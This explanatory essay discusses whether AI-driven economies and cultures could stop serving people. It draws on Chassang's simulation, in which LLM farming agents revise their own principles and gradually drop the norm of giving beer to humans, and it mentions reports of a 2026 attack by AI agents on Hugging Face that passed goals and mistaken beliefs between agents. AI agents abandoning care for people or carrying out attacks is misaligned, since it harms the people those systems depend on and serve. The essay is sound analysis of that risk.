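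Developers train AI models to do well on average, which means doing worse in rare situations. The models are therefore likely to serve small groups badly, along with anyone whose problem is new, and they may give no sign of it.

Kulveit and colleagues partly agree. They say existing institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. The disagreement is about what happens when institutions stop needing people. Duvenaud says that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and points out that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

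Comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies explains the harm it does today better than comparing it to a new species. That first comparison is less useful for predicting a world where AI does most of the work, because every market and bureaucracy so far has depended on human workers or customers.

### People as the paying audience

The researcher Tom Davidson objects that culture will keep serving people as long as they have money. AI may make better books and films than people do, but if people are still the main customers, it will make what they like.

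Duvenaud agrees that people with money will always find someone to entertain them. But he expects this to be a niche beside a much larger and faster culture that machines make for each other. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence on the countries they live in.

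A small niche could still be a very good place to live, with a culture richer than everything available today, even if it made up a tiny part of the total. Whether people could keep this culture matters more, and Duvenaud accepts that they might if property rights last and people keep control of their institutions. The cultural danger therefore depends heavily on what happens to the economy and the state.

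AI could also change what the audience wants. Another reader of Kulveit's essay thinks this would take superhuman powers of persuasion, which AI may develop only late. Someone replied under the essay that the philosopher William MacAskill has no such powers, yet helped build a movement that led many people to change careers or give away large sums. But many of those people would say, after much reflection, that they are glad they did. So showing that AI had changed how people spend their money wouldn't be enough to show that it had captured their wants.

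People might also use AI to defend themselves. Conversations with AI have already weakened conspiracy beliefs, and Duvenaud thinks trustworthy AI advisers are the best reason for hope. He worries that governments and companies won't let ordinary people have advisers that are fully on their side, especially when those people want to organise against them. One reader puts the chance of an existential disaster from harmful ideas at perhaps 10% even with such advisers.

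### Why group selection wouldn't protect people

Among people, a norm of helping others can spread because it helps the group grow. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) uses a model to examine whether a norm of looking after people could persist in a population of AIs for a similar reason.

In the model, AI agents run 100 farms. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and a barley farmer has to trade with a hops farmer to make beer. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to give to people and how much to invest in expansion. Every round, 40 farms close and new ones replace them. Agents that invested more are more likely to win the new farms, which inherit the winner's written principles. The agents also revise those principles as they go.

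In the earlier example of Price's equation, helpers became a smaller share of each group, but groups with more helpers grew faster. In Chassang's model, both parts of the equation work against the norm of giving beer away. Agents that give beer away become a smaller share of their group, and groups with more of them grow more slowly. If everyone gives away half, the group has half as much to invest.

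Agents can defend the norm by refusing to trade with those who break it. Chassang used a language model to make the decisions and tested four starting sets of principles in ten runs of 100 rounds each.

| Starting principles | Share of beer given to people | Beer given to people | Total beer made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people at least half | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Also refuse partners who won't give at least 40% | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
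| Also refuse partners who don't enforce the norm themselves | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Enforce strictly only while sharing is common | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Requiring partners to enforce the norm kept sharing going longer than a simple ban on trading with selfish agents. But it prevented so much trade that people got hardly any more beer.

The strict rule has another weakness. Suppose strict enforcers give away half their beer, while selfish agents keep everything and trade only with each other. The enforcers grow faster only while selfish agents make up less than a third of the population. Above a third, the selfish agents take over, and the enforcers can recover only if their share climbs above two-thirds by chance. In a simplified version with ten farms and very rare changes of principle, the population would consist of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time in the long run.

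The most durable rule was the pragmatic one, in which agents relax their demands when sharing becomes rare, so they aren't wiped out while in the minority. Even under this rule, sharing declined. The agents usually weakened the principle of sharing as they revised their principles, or replaced it with advice about growth and which seeds to plant, rather than renouncing it.

The model leaves out human control, and people don't pay for the beer. Davidson expects that they would, in which case supplying beer could fund expansion instead of slowing it. The agents can also read each other's principles, which real companies might not allow. The decline also depends on principles changing, and one of Kulveit's readers argues that AIs could keep their values fixed much more easily than people can. If they did, a population that began by sharing would go on sharing. Chassang's results are therefore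 a warning only about AIs that rewrite their own principles while competing for resources.

### When stronger groups would help

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) compares people who ask AI for suggestions but do the work themselves with people who let AI do most of it. The result is more hopeful because, in the model, the careful norm helps the group that adopts it.

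Everyone in the model tries to learn from the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better and become the next models to copy. On average, the best of N learners reaches a skill of about

previous best − α + β × (ln N + 0.58)

where α is the typical learning error and β measures how much results vary. Say that α is 5 and β is 1 without AI, and that a group has 100 learners. Using AI for suggestions cuts the error by 20% and the variation by 5%. Letting it do the work cuts both by half.

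| | Average learner, compared with the previous best | Best of 100 learners, compared with the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives suggestions | 3.5 below | 0.9 above |
| AI does the work | 2.2 below | 0.1 above |

A person therefore does better by letting AI do the work, but a group where everyone does this improves far more slowly. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, heavy use of AI took over when people could copy anyone, but lighter use could win when people learned within their own group, typically more than 90% of the time. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong support from real data, and that AI might speed up learning enough to offset the loss of variety.

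The two models differ in who benefits from the norm. Using AI lightly makes a human group more skilled, so group selection can favour that norm. But a group of AIs gains nothing from giving beer to people, so stronger boundaries between AI groups wouldn't preserve that norm.

This is also a problem for Robin Hanson's hopeful 2026 view that digital minds could restore the selection human culture has lost. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly, so many societies with different norms could compete, and those with ruinous norms would shrink. But the surviving norms would be those that suited digital minds. Hanson has long been willing to count such minds as humanity's descendants, so he could regard this as a success, but someone who cares about the people alive today has less reason to do so.

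### Do AI agents influence one another?

This matters more if AI agents pick up ideas from each other. The largest test so far is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared what agents wrote before and after they commented on another agent's post. On average, an agent's later posts were about as similar in meaning to that post as its earlier ones were. The result was much the same for random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. Agents also didn't start to write more like their own most popular posts, and no agent kept a leading position for long.

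Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed about 179,000 agents over 100 days and found that the site's forums developed their own ways of writing. Vocabulary grew further apart in 816 of the 861 pairs of forums compared. But agents that stayed a long time didn't grow more alike. Newcomers already wrote like the forum they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed active about two days longer on average than those that didn't.

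So the forums changed mainly because of which agents joined and which stayed. This is still selection, though very weak, and it resembles Chassang's model, where successful agents multiply and the rest disappear. The instructions people had written for the agents may explain much of the sorting. By contrast, Chassang cites reports on a 2026 attack by AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that agents can pass findings, goals and even mistaken beliefs to later agents. Moltbook's agents mostly chatted, while agents working on a shared task have more reason to use what others have learned.

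### What would favour each view

Sahoo proposes measuring how much popular culture people make, how many decisions they make about what to distribute, and how much of their social contact is with other people. The amount of culture people make can't settle the dispute, because they could still choose what they liked from songs and films made by AI. A fall in their share of distribution decisions would be more worrying, but recommendation software has been taking over those decisions for years, so a fall would also fit the view that AI intensifies an old misalignment.

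The evidence for a new kind of misalignment would be better if an idea kept spreading among AI agents, through several generations of models, after people had lost interest in it or tried to remove it. Sydney doesn't qualify, because it usually comes back only when a person prompts it. The case would be stronger if agents spent money or computing power spreading an idea and the people paying for them were worse off as a result.

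The continuity view would gain support if ideas circulating among AI agents faded once people stopped paying for them, and if remedies that worked on earlier products and media, such as lawsuits and design rules, also worked on AI. Hanson's hope would be more promising for people if AI populations that treated people well lasted at least as long as others, without anyone having to enforce the good treatment.

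Researchers could test some of this now by giving separate groups of AI agents their own budgets and watching which norms survive. But as long as machines need people to keep them running, nobody can observe how they would treat people they don't need.
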